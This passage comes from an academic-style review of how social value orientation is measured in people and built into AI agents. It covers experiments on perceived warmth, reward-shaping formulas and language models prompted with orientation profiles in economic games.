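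Warmth still mattered when the researchers included score in the same analysis. They standardized the predictors, so each odds ratio is for a change of one standard deviation. The odds ratios for warmth and score were 3.02 and 2.13 in the first experiment, 5.56 and 1.50 in the second, and 2.27 and 1.47 in the third.

Score was a much weaker predictor in the second experiment than in the first, probably because the payoffs had changed. In the first experiment, a person earned 1 point for each coin they collected and lost 2 points for each of their coins that an agent took. With the raised payoffs, they lost only the chance to collect that coin themselves, and their score depended mostly on how many coins the two players collected. People still preferred the agents that left their coins alone, so they seem to have minded the taking itself as well as its effect on their score.

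### What people could detect

People clearly noticed how the agents behaved. In the first experiment, they met each agent three times and rated its warmth fairly consistently (intraclass correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the third experiment, a single one-minute game produced a large difference between the two angles.

Participants did not necessarily detect a trait like the one psychologists measure in people. Some described the agents at 0° as aggressive or hostile, and one accused an agent of "being hateful and mean to me". But an agent at 0° gives no weight to its partner's losses, and only an agent with a negative angle would seek them out. Under the original payoffs, an agent at −45° values a coin in its partner's color three times as much as one in its own (2.12 against 0.71), so it should go for the partner's coins first, while an agent at 0° values both equally.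 With only about nine coins of each color in a game, people would have had trouble telling these two agents apart.

Different prosocial motives would be just as hard to distinguish. Under the original payoffs, an agent at any angle between 26.6° and 90° has reason to collect its own coins and leave its partner's. Perceived warmth should therefore jump somewhere around 18° to 27° and then stay about the same, instead of rising steadily with θ. McKee, Bai and Fiske tested only two angles, so their results can't show whether this happens. An agent with no θ, only a fixed rule against collecting its partner's coins, might seem just as warm.

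Some people felt guilty about taking coins from the agents at 45°. One wrote that an agent was too nice and that they had tried not to take many points from it. McKee, Bai and Fiske contrast this guilt with the claim by Karpus and colleagues, in a 2021 paper, that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. People can exploit an agent and still feel guilty, since some of those who felt bad had taken the coins anyway.

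### When competence counts against an agent

In the first two experiments, people liked an agent less the more competent it seemed, if its warmth was the same. The researchers had expected people to prefer competent agents. In the third experiment, perceived competence was unrelated to whether people chose the agent again (p = 0.88). McKee and colleagues wrote in the main text of the 2022 paper that competence was a significant predictor in this experiment once score was included, but the appendix gives p = 0.44. They corrected the text in the 2024 journal version.

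One likely reason is that a skilled selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins. People preferred the erratic agent at 0° to the steady one. In the first two experiments they also rated agents at 0° as more competent than agents at 45° (2.42 against 2.10 in the first), so "competent" may partly have meant "good at taking coins". In the journal version, McKee and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have led people to treat Coins as a contest and selfishness as skill. If this explanation is right, competence should count against agents at 0° but not those at 45°. The published analyses estimate a single effect of competence for all agents, so they don't test this prediction.

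Competence helps an agent when its skill serves the user. *LearnLM* (2024), a paper on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, found that students were more willing to use an AI tutor again if it seemed warm, and also if it seemed competent.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) found that competence also increased trust in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. They had 400 Americans play a trust game in which each participant had 10 tokens and could send some to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player could return any amount. Beforehand, participants read that the other player was a human or an AI agent, wanted what was best for the participant or for themselves, and had a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. Participants sent an average of 5.56 tokens to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones.

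| Description of the other player | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what's best for the participant | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Wants what's best for themselves | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Warmth mattered more than competence for trust in AI, contrary to what Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected, and it made a bigger difference for AI agents than for humans. That last difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and each token was worth a penny. The descriptions also called the warm player a partner and the cold one an opponent, so participants may have responded to those words as well as to the stated motive.

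### Reward, behavior and the AI label

An agent's reward does not by itself determine how much people like it. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), people negotiated with agents trained on either a selfish or a fair reward. They liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with the outcome, partly because they earned more points with them. But people rated one selfish agent, which had trained against a selfish partner, almost as highly as the fair agents. This is more evidence that people judge an agent by its behavior and results, since they can't see the reward it trained on.

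People can also respond differently when they know their partner is artificial. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people share less with artificial agents than with other people in dictator games, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. A dictator game is a decomposed game with a passive recipient, so this finding suggests that people's orientation is less generous toward machines. Participants also saw agents as less likeable and less competent than human partners.

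In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), two members of a group of three could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. Players labeled as human had about 1.5 times the odds of being included in the agreement and earned about £0.15 more per round than players labeled as AI. By contrast, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that people's cooperation depended on how the rest of their group behaved, not on whether it included an AI. People in that study received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, and a label may matter more when people can choose whom to leave out.

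*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players could talk before every round. With human partners, 40 percent of people used tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, and 15 percent cooperated unconditionally. With an AI, nobody used tit-for-tat, and 40 percent cooperated unconditionally.

This may show less about people's attitudes to AI than it seems to. The AI started by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves until the partner defects. If the AI rarely defected, some of the apparent unconditional cooperators might have retaliated against a partner that defected.

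An agent can also adjust to its partner instead of acting on a fixed angle. In the crossing games that Yang and colleagues studied, telling a language model only that the two players' angles should be complementary lowered the predicted risk of a collision with a human player. But copies of the same program scored poorly when they played each other unless their instructions also covered which player had the advantage, because identical agents need some difference in their situations to settle which of them yields.

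### Practice partners for a selfish learner

Madhushani and colleagues varied the partners by training agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° together in versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players walk around collecting green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, each player's share of green tokens becomes its probability of cooperating. Someone with three green tokens and one red counts as cooperating with a probability of 75 percent. Both players receive their expected payoffs, then start collecting again.

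In their Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector gets 2 whatever the partner does. In Chicken, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

The weighted-sum formula predicts how each agent should play a single encounter, given the probability that the agent assigns to its partner cooperating. The values below are calculated from the payoffs.

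| θ | Stag Hunt: cooperate if the partner's chance of cooperating is | Chicken: cooperate if that chance is | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | Above 68% | Below 23% | Always defect |
| 0° | Above 50% | Below 50% | Always defect |
| 60° | Above 18% | Below 98% | Always cooperate |
| 75° | Above 11% | Always | Always cooperate |

In the Stag Hunt, whether cooperation or defection is better therefore depends on the partner at all of these angles. A higher angle only lowers how confident an agent must be that its partner will cooperate before it risks cooperating itself, as it did for Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial hunters.

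In all three games, agents with higher angles held a larger share of green tokens. For comparison, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents in the same way but with no social term, and these all held similar mixes of tokens.

The researchers then stopped training the agents and used them as partners for a new agent trained only on its own reward. They trained a second new agent in the same way, but its partners were the four agents that had no social term. The angles could therefore affect the first new agent only through its partners.

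In the Stag Hunt, the agents without a social term had all learned to defect, so the learner that trained with them always defected. The learner that trained with partners with different angles tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, the learner with varied partners did the reverse, defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors. The other learner in Chicken sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, but didn't adjust to its partner.

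#### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma failed

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learners defected against every partner. Partners with low angles always defected, and those with high angles always cooperated. Defecting earns a selfish player more against either kind, so a learner gained nothing by finding out which kind it had met.

Human partners would have given the learner a reason to find out how each of them responds. In Kuhlman and Marshello's experiment, prosocial people stopped cooperating with a partner who always defected, and individualists cooperated with a partner who played tit-for-tat. If some of the learner's partners had reciprocated like this, it would have gained by cooperating with them. Partners with a fixed angle do not reciprocate in this way in a game with these payoffs.

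The omission mattered because the learners later faced partners that did reciprocate. Madhushani and colleagues tested them with ten kinds of unfamiliar partner, some of which played tit-for-tat or stopped cooperating for good after one or two defections. A learner that always defects soon loses the cooperation of such partners.

#### Mixed results with unfamiliar partners

For each kind of test partner, the researchers gave the best-performing agent a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, then averaged the scores. In a second training method, learners practiced with earlier, less skilled versions of their partners as well as the final ones. The table includes the five-player mushroom game, which had four test situations.

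| Game | Partners with different angles | Partners with no social term | Different angles, plus earlier versions | No social term, plus earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Mushroom game | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

Madhushani and colleagues conclude that diverse partners help in some situations, but the scores support this only weakly. Learners whose partners had different angles scored higher in two of the eight comparisons, by only 0.020 in the Stag Hunt and 0.007 in the mushroom game, both without practice with earlier versions. When learners also practiced with earlier versions, those whose partners had no social term scored higher in all four games.

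The Chicken result depends partly on the choice of test partners. The learner that had practiced with varied angles did better against partners that always cooperated, because it nearly always defected against them. It did worse against partners that cooperated about 40 percent of the time. Most of the test partners defected often or always, so a test with more cooperators might have reversed the result.

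The Stag Hunt advantage is also hard to explain. Madhushani and colleagues attribute the learner's higher score to cooperation with cooperative partners. They also write that it lost nothing by occasionally cooperating with defectors, but under their payoffs, cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting earns 2.

The 0.020 advantage in the Stag Hunt could be due to chance, since each score is an average over only three training runs. Larger gaps appeared in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the learners defected against every test partner and so should have scored about the same. There, the learners that had practiced with varied angles scored 0.039 lower with one training method and 0.081 lower with the other. The researchers don't explain these gaps.

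## 2023 to 2026: language models told or tested for an orientation

A designer can give a language model a social value orientation by describing it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This doesn't change the model's reward or training, so the model can act on one orientation in one prompt and a different one in the next. By contrast, an agent trained on a 45° reward keeps the behavior it learned from that reward.

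Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested how well eight early models, including GPT-4 and Claude, could adopt an assigned orientation. They asked each model to describe a person with an altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or "hyper-competitive" value system, told it to pretend to be that person, and gave it the six main items of the slider measure. GPT-4 came closest to the assigned orientations. Nearly all the models did well as prosocial people and worse as competitive ones, perhaps because safety training had discouraged text that might seem harmful.

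Some of the errors were misreadings. In the paper's example, a model playing an altruist chose 85 for itself and 50 for the other person on an item where it could have given the other person 85 without reducing its own payoff. Its explanation swapped the two payoffs.

### Two centipede games

Saponara, Abels and colleagues tested whether a described orientation carries over to a different task. They used the two versions of the centipede game that Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues had run with people. Players A and B take turns either taking 75 percent of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the partner 25 percent, or passing. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn.

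The last column below, calculated with the weighted-sum formula, gives the angle above which a player should pass even if the partner is certain to take at the next turn.

| Turn | Player | Payoffs from taking (own, other's) | Payoffs if the partner takes next | Pass if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 20, 60 | 11.3° |
| 2 | B | 60, 20 | 30, 90 | 23.2° |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 40, 120 | 29.1° |
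| 4 | B | 120, 40 | 50, 150 | 32.5° |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | 60, 180 | 34.7° |

On the sixth turn, B can take 180 and leave A 60. If B passes, both get nothing in the "zero-end" game and an equal split in the "fair-end" game. A selfish B takes the 180 in either game. A selfish A who expects this takes on turn 5, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so A takes 30 on turn 1 and leaves B 10. A player at 45° passes on every turn before the sixth.

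People did neither. Their chance of taking rose by about 12 percentage points per turn in the zero-end game and stayed near 20 percent in the fair-end game. Games lasted modestly longer with prosocial players, ending on average at turn 2.92 if neither player was prosocial, 3.20 if one was and 3.43 if both were.

#### Play with and without a profile

Saponara, Abels and colleagues used four GPT models from OpenAI and four open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, all with reasoning switched off. At each turn, they recorded the probability the model assigned to taking. Some prompts told the model it was a participant, and others told it that it was an expert predicting what a participant would do.

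By default, three of the models were nearly certain to choose "take" on most turns, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game. Most models played the two games similarly, although people played one very differently from the other.

The researchers then added a profile to the prompt. It listed the six slider choices of someone in the human study, with the resulting score and category, and told the model either to act accordingly or that the participant would act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 profiles and averaged the results, giving more weight to profiles more common among the participants.

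Each model's error was the absolute difference between its probability of taking and people's, averaged over the six turns. For example, if people took 20 percent of the time on every turn, a model that always took would have an error of 0.8, and a player who tossed a coin would have one of 0.3.

| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Average error by default | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
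| Average reduction in error | 25% | 36% |
| Lowest error with profiles | About 0.1 (Qwen3.5-27B) | About 0.1 (GPT-5.4 Mini) |
| Models that beat a coin toss with profiles | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The profiles helped, but most models still matched people poorly. In the zero-end game, only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini did better than a coin toss. A coin toss does fairly well there because people's chance of taking rises from low to high, so 50 percent is a reasonable guess on average. In the fair-end game, people took only about 20 percent of the time, so a player who always passed would have an error of about 0.2, lower than the models' average of 0.28.

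A low error does not show that a model understood the game. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best result in the fair-end game but passed the human study's comprehension test less than 23 percent of the time.

The error measure is also flawed, because the human probability for each turn comes only from games that reached it, while the models' averages include every profile on every turn. By the later turns, the people most inclined to take have already ended their games. Suppose half of all people always take and half always pass. Half of the players take on turn 1, half of those asked take on turn 2, and nobody takes from turn 3 on. A model that imitated each person perfectly would still average 50 percent on all six turns, for an error of 0.33.

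Because the measure compares averages, a model could also score well if its prosocial profiles took and its selfish ones passed. So the researchers checked how taking depended on the slider score in the profile. Across all models, a higher score made taking less likely on every turn except the last turn of the zero-end game. There the probability of taking stayed above 80 percent and rose slightly with the score, which makes sense because passing would leave both players with nothing. A model that had only linked the word "prosocial" with passing would have passed there too, so the models seem to have responded to the payoffs.

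### Slider scores without a stable orientation

Saponara, Abels and colleagues also gave the models the slider measure without any profile. The models scored higher on average when the researchers asked them to predict a participant's choice than when they asked for the models' own preferences. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial with this change.

Listing each item's nine options in reverse order lowered the average score, which could be due to a habit of picking early options. A program that always picked the first option would score 30.5° in the standard order, which counts as prosocial, but 14.7° in the reverse order, which counts as individualist. Not every model had this habit, since GPT-5.4's score rose when the order was reversed.

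The models' scores did not predict their default play in the centipede games. With eight models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship, and even among people, slider scores correlate fairly weakly with cooperation. The sensitivity to wording and order is better evidence against a stable orientation. People's scores, by contrast, are fairly stable from one week to the next.

A language model can act on an orientation given in a prompt without having a stable one of its own. Its training text includes many accounts of how generous, selfish and competitive people behave, and given a profile, it can use this knowledge to predict what such a person would do. Without a profile, the prompt leaves open what kind of person is choosing, so small changes in wording can change the answer. A model with a stable orientation would weigh its own payoff and the other party's in roughly the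 same way across wordings and tasks, without being told how.

A model's role can also affect how prosocial it seems. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sorted the reasoning that models wrote while sharing a resource into orientation categories. In every game, less powerful agents wrote more prosocial reasoning than the agents in charge. When GPT-4o was the leader, its reasoning was classed as prosocial 78 percent of the time in one game, 90 percent in another and 50 percent in a third. Written reasoning is weaker evidence of orientation than an allocation. In one example classed as prosocial, the agent left the resource alone so that it would regrow, which could also have been in its own interest.

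### A number, a label or a description

Two other studies gave models an angle and let them play in groups. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) used a game called Port of Mars, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used a fishing game. Their prompts differed from each other and from the one in the centipede study.

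| Study | Number | Category | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede games | Slider score | Named | The six slider choices |
| Port of Mars | Angle | Not named, but the prompt lists the range for each category | A definition of SVO |
| Fishing game | Angle | Named | A definition of SVO, the ranges, and how each type behaves |

#### Port of Mars

Slumbers and colleagues gave five players, all run by Gemini 1.5 Flash, social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. In the game, the players are settlers on Mars. Their settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round, and if it reaches zero, nobody wins. Each player gets 10 coins a round to spend on the settlement's health or on resources that earn points.

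The player at −15° spent about 3 coins a round on health and finished with about 10 points. The player at 60° spent about 7 coins a round and finished with 4 points. Some cards also let players gain points at the settlement's expense. The player at −15° took 60 percent of these opportunities, and the player at 60° took 20 percent.

The angle seems to have affected players' decisions at least partly through its category label. In the paper's sample outputs, players converted their angle to a category before deciding, as in "My SVO angle is -15 degrees, which classifies me as Competitive". Players at 0° and 15° both fall in the individualistic range, so any consistent difference between them would have to come from the angle itself.

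The prompt's sample answers also influenced the players. In one sample, a player sees a chance to pursue its own goals and contributes as little as possible to the settlement's health. Slumbers and colleagues quote a private plan that the −15° player wrote as leader to show that it was urging others to contribute while holding back itself. The plan repeats that sample answer almost word for word.

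Descriptions can also exaggerate differences between people. In an earlier test, Slumbers and colleagues gave the players descriptions of four cultural types from a human study of the game. The two community-minded types spent 32 and 34 coins on health, while the two individualist types spent 17 and 13. The human study had found no significant difference among the four types.

#### Elected leaders

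In the fishing game, eight agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. With a full lake and the average factor of 2, each agent can catch 6.25 tons without shrinking the stock. Only leaders had an assigned orientation. The table shows results for GPT-4o in groups with one permanent leader and a prompt that encouraged honesty.

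| Leader's category | Leader's average monthly catch (tons) | Runs in which the lake lasted six months | Group's total catch (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0 | 80% | 182 |
| Prosocial | 4.9 | 90% | 221 |
| Individualistic | 9.1 | 40% | 165 |
| Competitive | 34.7 | 0% | 101 |

In other runs, the agents elected a leader each month from four candidates and mostly chose prosocial or altruistic ones. Across all the models tested, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more in total than groups without a leader, and their lakes lasted more than twice as long.

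The result for leaders was the opposite in Port of Mars, where settlements survived least often when the leader's angle was 30° or 60°. The leader's power may explain the difference. In Port of Mars, a leader influences others mainly by talking, and a selfish leader can persuade others to contribute. In the fishing game, the leader also sets the group's policy, and a competitive leader can catch a third of the lake's fish in one month.

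The fishing results could easily come from the label and description alone. The prompt describes competitive people as trying to minimize others' outcomes, so a model that takes 35 tons may be following an instruction. Faulkner and colleagues drew each leader's exact angle at random from its category's range, but they report the catches only by category, so the effect of the angle itself is unclear.

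The ranges also mix two scales. Both studies took their category boundaries from the slider measure, where a perfect altruist scores 61.39° and a perfect competitor −16.26°. Faulkner and colleagues then extended the outer ranges to 90° and −45°, the angles of the ideal altruist and competitor on the circle. About 87 percent of the angles in each extended range are more extreme than the score of a perfect altruist or competitor on the slider measure.

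Mismatched prompts could test whether the label or the number has more effect on the size of a leader's catch. For example, a prompt could give the leader an angle of 25° but call it competitive.

### Training a language model on someone else's payoff

Researchers can also change a model's preferences by training it further. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, each trained on choices calculated from a utility function. One imitated a purely self-interested player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn, and the other imitated a morally motivated player. The calculations used fixed beliefs about what other players would do, so the training examples reflected those beliefs as well as a preference.

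In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open language models in two-player social dilemmas using reinforcement learning, which makes the models more like the agents in earlier sections. The models were initially inclined to cooperate but became greedy when each agent learned only from its own reward. In another version, each agent received the sum of both players' rewards, which ranks outcomes the same way as a weighted sum at 45°.

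An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, so Piche and colleagues preferred a method that leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to each training update based on how an action affects the partner. The term favors actions that help the partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has done worse. In effect, the weight on the partner's outcome can change sign during a game. The resulting agents cooperated with each other but withheld cooperation from greedy partners, much as Ackermann and colleagues' participants became less generous toward people who had acted selfishly.

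## What the orientation parameter keeps of the human trait and what it drops

People differ in how they weigh their own outcomes against a stranger's. Many also care about equality, form expectations about their partners and treat some partners better than others. The two formulas for writing an orientation into an agent's reward each keep only some of these features, and they don't keep the same ones.

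| Feature of the human trait | Weighted-sum formula | Target-share formula |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trade-off between own and other's outcome | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong |
| Differences between individuals | Yes | Yes |
| Step from given to effective payoffs | Yes | Yes, but the effective payoffs change during play |
| Preference for equality | No | Yes, at 45° |
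| Dependence on beliefs about the partner | Not in separable games | Yes, even in some separable games |
| Response to the partner's conduct | No | Only to who has earned more |
| Different treatment of different people | No | No |

### What both formulas keep

θ can take any value, so both formulas treat orientation as a continuum, as Griesinger and Livingston did. The same number does not always mean the same trade-off, however. One of the methods that Mohamed and colleagues tested adds a weighted sum to an agent's own score, which therefore counts twice. If the added part has a weight of 1, an agent set to 45° gives its own score a total weight of 1.71 and the others' mean score a weight of 0.71. This corresponds to an angle of 22.5°, exactly half the setting.

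Both formulas also allow individual differences, although engineers have used a narrower range than psychologists have found. McKee, Gemp and colleagues drew the angles in each heterogeneous population from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. If everyone in Murphy and colleagues' sample had the ideal angle for their type, the standard deviation would be about 25°. McKee, Gemp and colleagues also left out negative angles because earlier work on shared rewards had nothing comparable. Their populations therefore had no competitors.

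The step from given to effective payoffs is simplest in the weighted-sum formula, where each outcome has one fixed effective value. With a target share and running totals, the value of an apple depends on what everyone has earned recently. Suppose an agent has a 45° target and a penalty of 0.5 for each degree away from it, and the others' totals average 10. Another apple raises the agent's utility by 3.2 if its own total is 5, but lowers it by 0.4 if its total is 10. The agent still acts on transformed payoffs, as Kelley and Thibaut proposed, but no single effective matrix describes the whole game.

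### Equality

The weighted-sum formula has no term for equality. The target-share formula favors equality at a target of 45°, but the same target also sets how generous the agent is. A designer who wants a more generous agent has to raise the target above 45°, and the agent then prefers to have less than the others. The formula also cannot represent the individualists in van den Bergh and colleagues' experiments, who demanded equal outcomes, because an agent with an individualistic target of 0° prefers the others to have nothing.

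In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Yu Wei and colleagues tried to restore equality with the exponent ρ. The table shows the value their formula gives to three ways of dividing 200 points when the agent weights itself and its partner equally.

| Payoffs (own, other's) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
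| 150, 50 | 100 | 95 | 89 | 87 |
| 200, 0 | 100 | 63 | 6 | 0 |

The column for ρ = 1 shows the plain weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a product of powers of the two rewards, so the agent assigns a value of zero to any outcome that leaves one player with nothing.

One parameter sets how much the partner counts and the other, ρ, sets how much equality counts, a distinction that a single angle cannot make. Besides their tests in Clean Up, Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest with ρ at 0.6. These pairs earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for joint-gain maximizers and 0.49 for selfish agents. Concern for the partner seems to explain most of this result, since performance did not change significantly when Wei and colleagues varied ρ between 1 and −1 in groups of five. Selfish pairs already divided the apples in Harvest almost equally (0.99 on a scale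 where 1 is perfect equality), so there was little inequality for a preference for equality to reduce.

The new formula still leaves out some human behavior. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tend not to punish free riders, and the formula may explain why. A fine lowers both players' rewards, which lowers the utility of the agent imposing it unless the fine improves later behavior enough to make up for the loss. The envious agents that Hughes and colleagues trained had a more immediate reason to fine others, because their utility fell when others earned more than they did.

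### Expectations about the partner

People who expect others to cooperate are more likely to cooperate themselves. Neither formula includes this expectation, but a learning agent forms something similar when it learns to predict its future reward. The formula partly determines whether that prediction affects the agent's choice.

The difference shows in the game where two players each choose between 85/85 and 100/50. The table gives the values for two players at 45°, one using each formula. The penalty is 2 for each degree away from the target.

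| Own choice | Other's choice | Payoffs (own, other's) | Weighted sum | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85/85 | 85/85 | 170, 170 | 240.4 | 170 |
| 100/50 | 85/85 | 185, 135 | 226.3 | 167.2 |
| 85/85 | 100/50 | 135, 185 | 226.3 | 117.2 |
| 100/50 | 100/50 | 150, 150 | 212.1 | 150 |

The weighted-sum player picks the even split whatever the partner does. The target-share player does best by matching the partner, and should pick the even split only if the partner is more than 92 percent likely to do the same. With a larger penalty, that threshold falls toward 50 percent. An agent given a 45° target may therefore defect because it doubts its partner will cooperate, as an inequality-averse person might.

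Prosocial people also expect more cooperation from others than proselfs do. Agents trained in one population draw their partners from the same pool, so a similar link between orientation and expectation would have to come from how partners respond to each agent. Kelley and Stahelski explained human competitors' beliefs in the same way. Researchers could test this explanation in agents by comparing the rewards that agents with different angles predict when they meet the same unfamiliar partner.

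### Conduct in the reward and in the policy

People tend to become less generous toward someone who has acted selfishly and more generous toward someone who has been kind. A weighted-sum agent gives its partner's reward the same weight either way. A target-share agent with running totals does become less generous when its partner gets ahead, but it reacts the same way whether the partner exploited it or was lucky. It also has no incentive to reward a kind partner who has earned the same as it has, whereas most of Ackermann and colleagues' participants did reward such a partner.

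An agent may behave as if its reward included a term that it lacks, because its policy can depend on what its partner has done. Madhushani and colleagues trained selfish agents that adjusted to their partners in this way in the Stag Hunt and Chicken, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where none of the agents' training partners reciprocated.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, produced reciprocity without programming any partner to reciprocate. Before each training episode, Baker sorted the agents into random groups. Each agent received random weights for its own reward and for the reward of every other member of its group, scaled to add up to 1, and gave no weight to anyone outside the group. Agents saw all these weights only with random error, and the size of the error varied from agent to agent.

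Baker's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is separable. Cooperating costs a player 2 and gives the partner 4. A simplified calculation shows how uncertainty about one's own weights can lead to reciprocity. Suppose the partner knows its weights and considers one round at a time:

1. The two players are in the same group in half of all episodes.
2. The partner cooperates if its weight on the other player is more than half its weight on itself. With random weights, this happens 75 percent of the time when they share a group, and never when they don't.
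3. If the partner cooperates, the two must therefore be in the same group. If it defects, the chance that they are is only 20 percent.
4. An agent that can't see its own weights should expect to give equal weight to both players after the partner cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.
5. After the partner defects, the agent should expect a weight of only 0.1 on the partner, and cooperating is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4.

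The agent should copy its partner because the partner's move is evidence about whether the agent itself benefits when the partner does, not because it is rewarding kindness.

After training, Baker tested the agents with all the weight on their own reward and no uncertainty, which amounts to an orientation of 0°. They cooperated with copies of themselves, and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained only on their own reward always ended up defecting against each other. Reciprocity never appeared when group members shared rewards almost equally and saw their weights exactly. But the standard for reciprocity in that comparison was low, since an agent only had to defect one more time in ten rounds against the defector than against the cooperator.

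Baker also looked for reputation in groups of three. The tested agent watched another player's games, then played against it for the first time in the final round. It usually defected against players that had always defected and cooperated with those that had always cooperated. Agents trained with no uncertainty did not learn this. In a harder test, the agent had to remember a cooperative partner from earlier rounds and distinguish it from a defector. It cooperated with the better partner up to 60 percent more often, but only in some training runs. Baker later tried negative weights too and found that reputation emerged much more reliably, which suggests that leaving out competitors hinders this.

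These results show that a reward without a term for reciprocity can still produce reciprocal behavior, but not that the agents reciprocate for its own sake. Ackermann and colleagues' participants rewarded kind partners who could do nothing for them in return. Baker's agents faced the new partner only in the final round, but they had no information that it was final, so later reward remained a possible reason to cooperate. Telling the agents which round was the last would test whether they still reciprocate when they have nothing left to gain.

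### Who the other person is

A person may care a great deal about a friend and hardly at all about a rival. Both formulas drop this distinction because they use only the mean of everyone else's rewards, which doesn't show who earned what. McKee, Gemp and colleagues cite a 1985 psychology paper on how people perceive social distributions in support of using the mean.

Suppose an agent in a group of five has 10 points. The other four might have 10 each, or one might have 40 and the rest nothing. Neither formula distinguishes these cases, because the others' mean is 10 in both. Hughes and colleagues' formula for envy and guilt does, because it compares the agent with each of the others. At their best settings, its value is 10 in the first case and about −28 in the second. But it measures only how far the others are from the agent, not how far they are from each other. If the agent has nothing,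 the formula gives the same value in both cases, because the others are ahead by 40 in total either way.

Wei and colleagues' formula for larger groups includes each agent's reward separately. With equal weights and ρ at 0.2, its value is 10 when all five agents have 10, but about 0.2 when the agent itself has 10, one other has 40 and three have nothing. The formula also allows a different weight for each other agent, so a designer could represent friends and rivals. Baker's random weights do this directly, and Toghi and colleagues' second angle does it for two classes of road user, automated cars and human drivers.

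Agents can also learn a policy that treats partners differently. In Baker's Prisoner's Buddy game, five agents repeatedly choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents never formed pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random weights on one another's rewards formed pairs and mostly kept them until the end, even though Baker tested them with no weight on others' rewards.

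This kind of loyalty can harm outsiders. In another of Baker's games, three agents compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. After training with high uncertainty, a single agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode because the other two kept it away from the food. Total reward rose and total deaths fell, so these agents would look more cooperative than selfish ones by the usual measures.

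People also differ in what they value, and others have to infer this from what they see. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy (estimating how someone else is doing) from motivational empathy (caring about it). Both formulas cover only the caring, because the agent receives the others' rewards as numbers. An agent that judges others by its own reward instead can misjudge anyone with different tastes. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Agents using their method still divided the total return more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards. But under every method, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and ended up with about twice the return, so even agents that knew the true rewards did not take these differences into account.

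### A cause in agents, evidence in people

A designer sets θ before training, while a slider score comes from choices a person has already made. The two numbers are easy to confuse because they look alike.

Slumbers and colleagues, for example, applied the slider measure's category boundaries to angles measured from zero. If an agent that chooses by a weighted sum took the slider measure once with each of their five values of θ, two of the five would fall into a different category.

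| Angle | Category from the boundaries | Slider score of a weighted-sum chooser | Category from that score |
|---|---|---|---|
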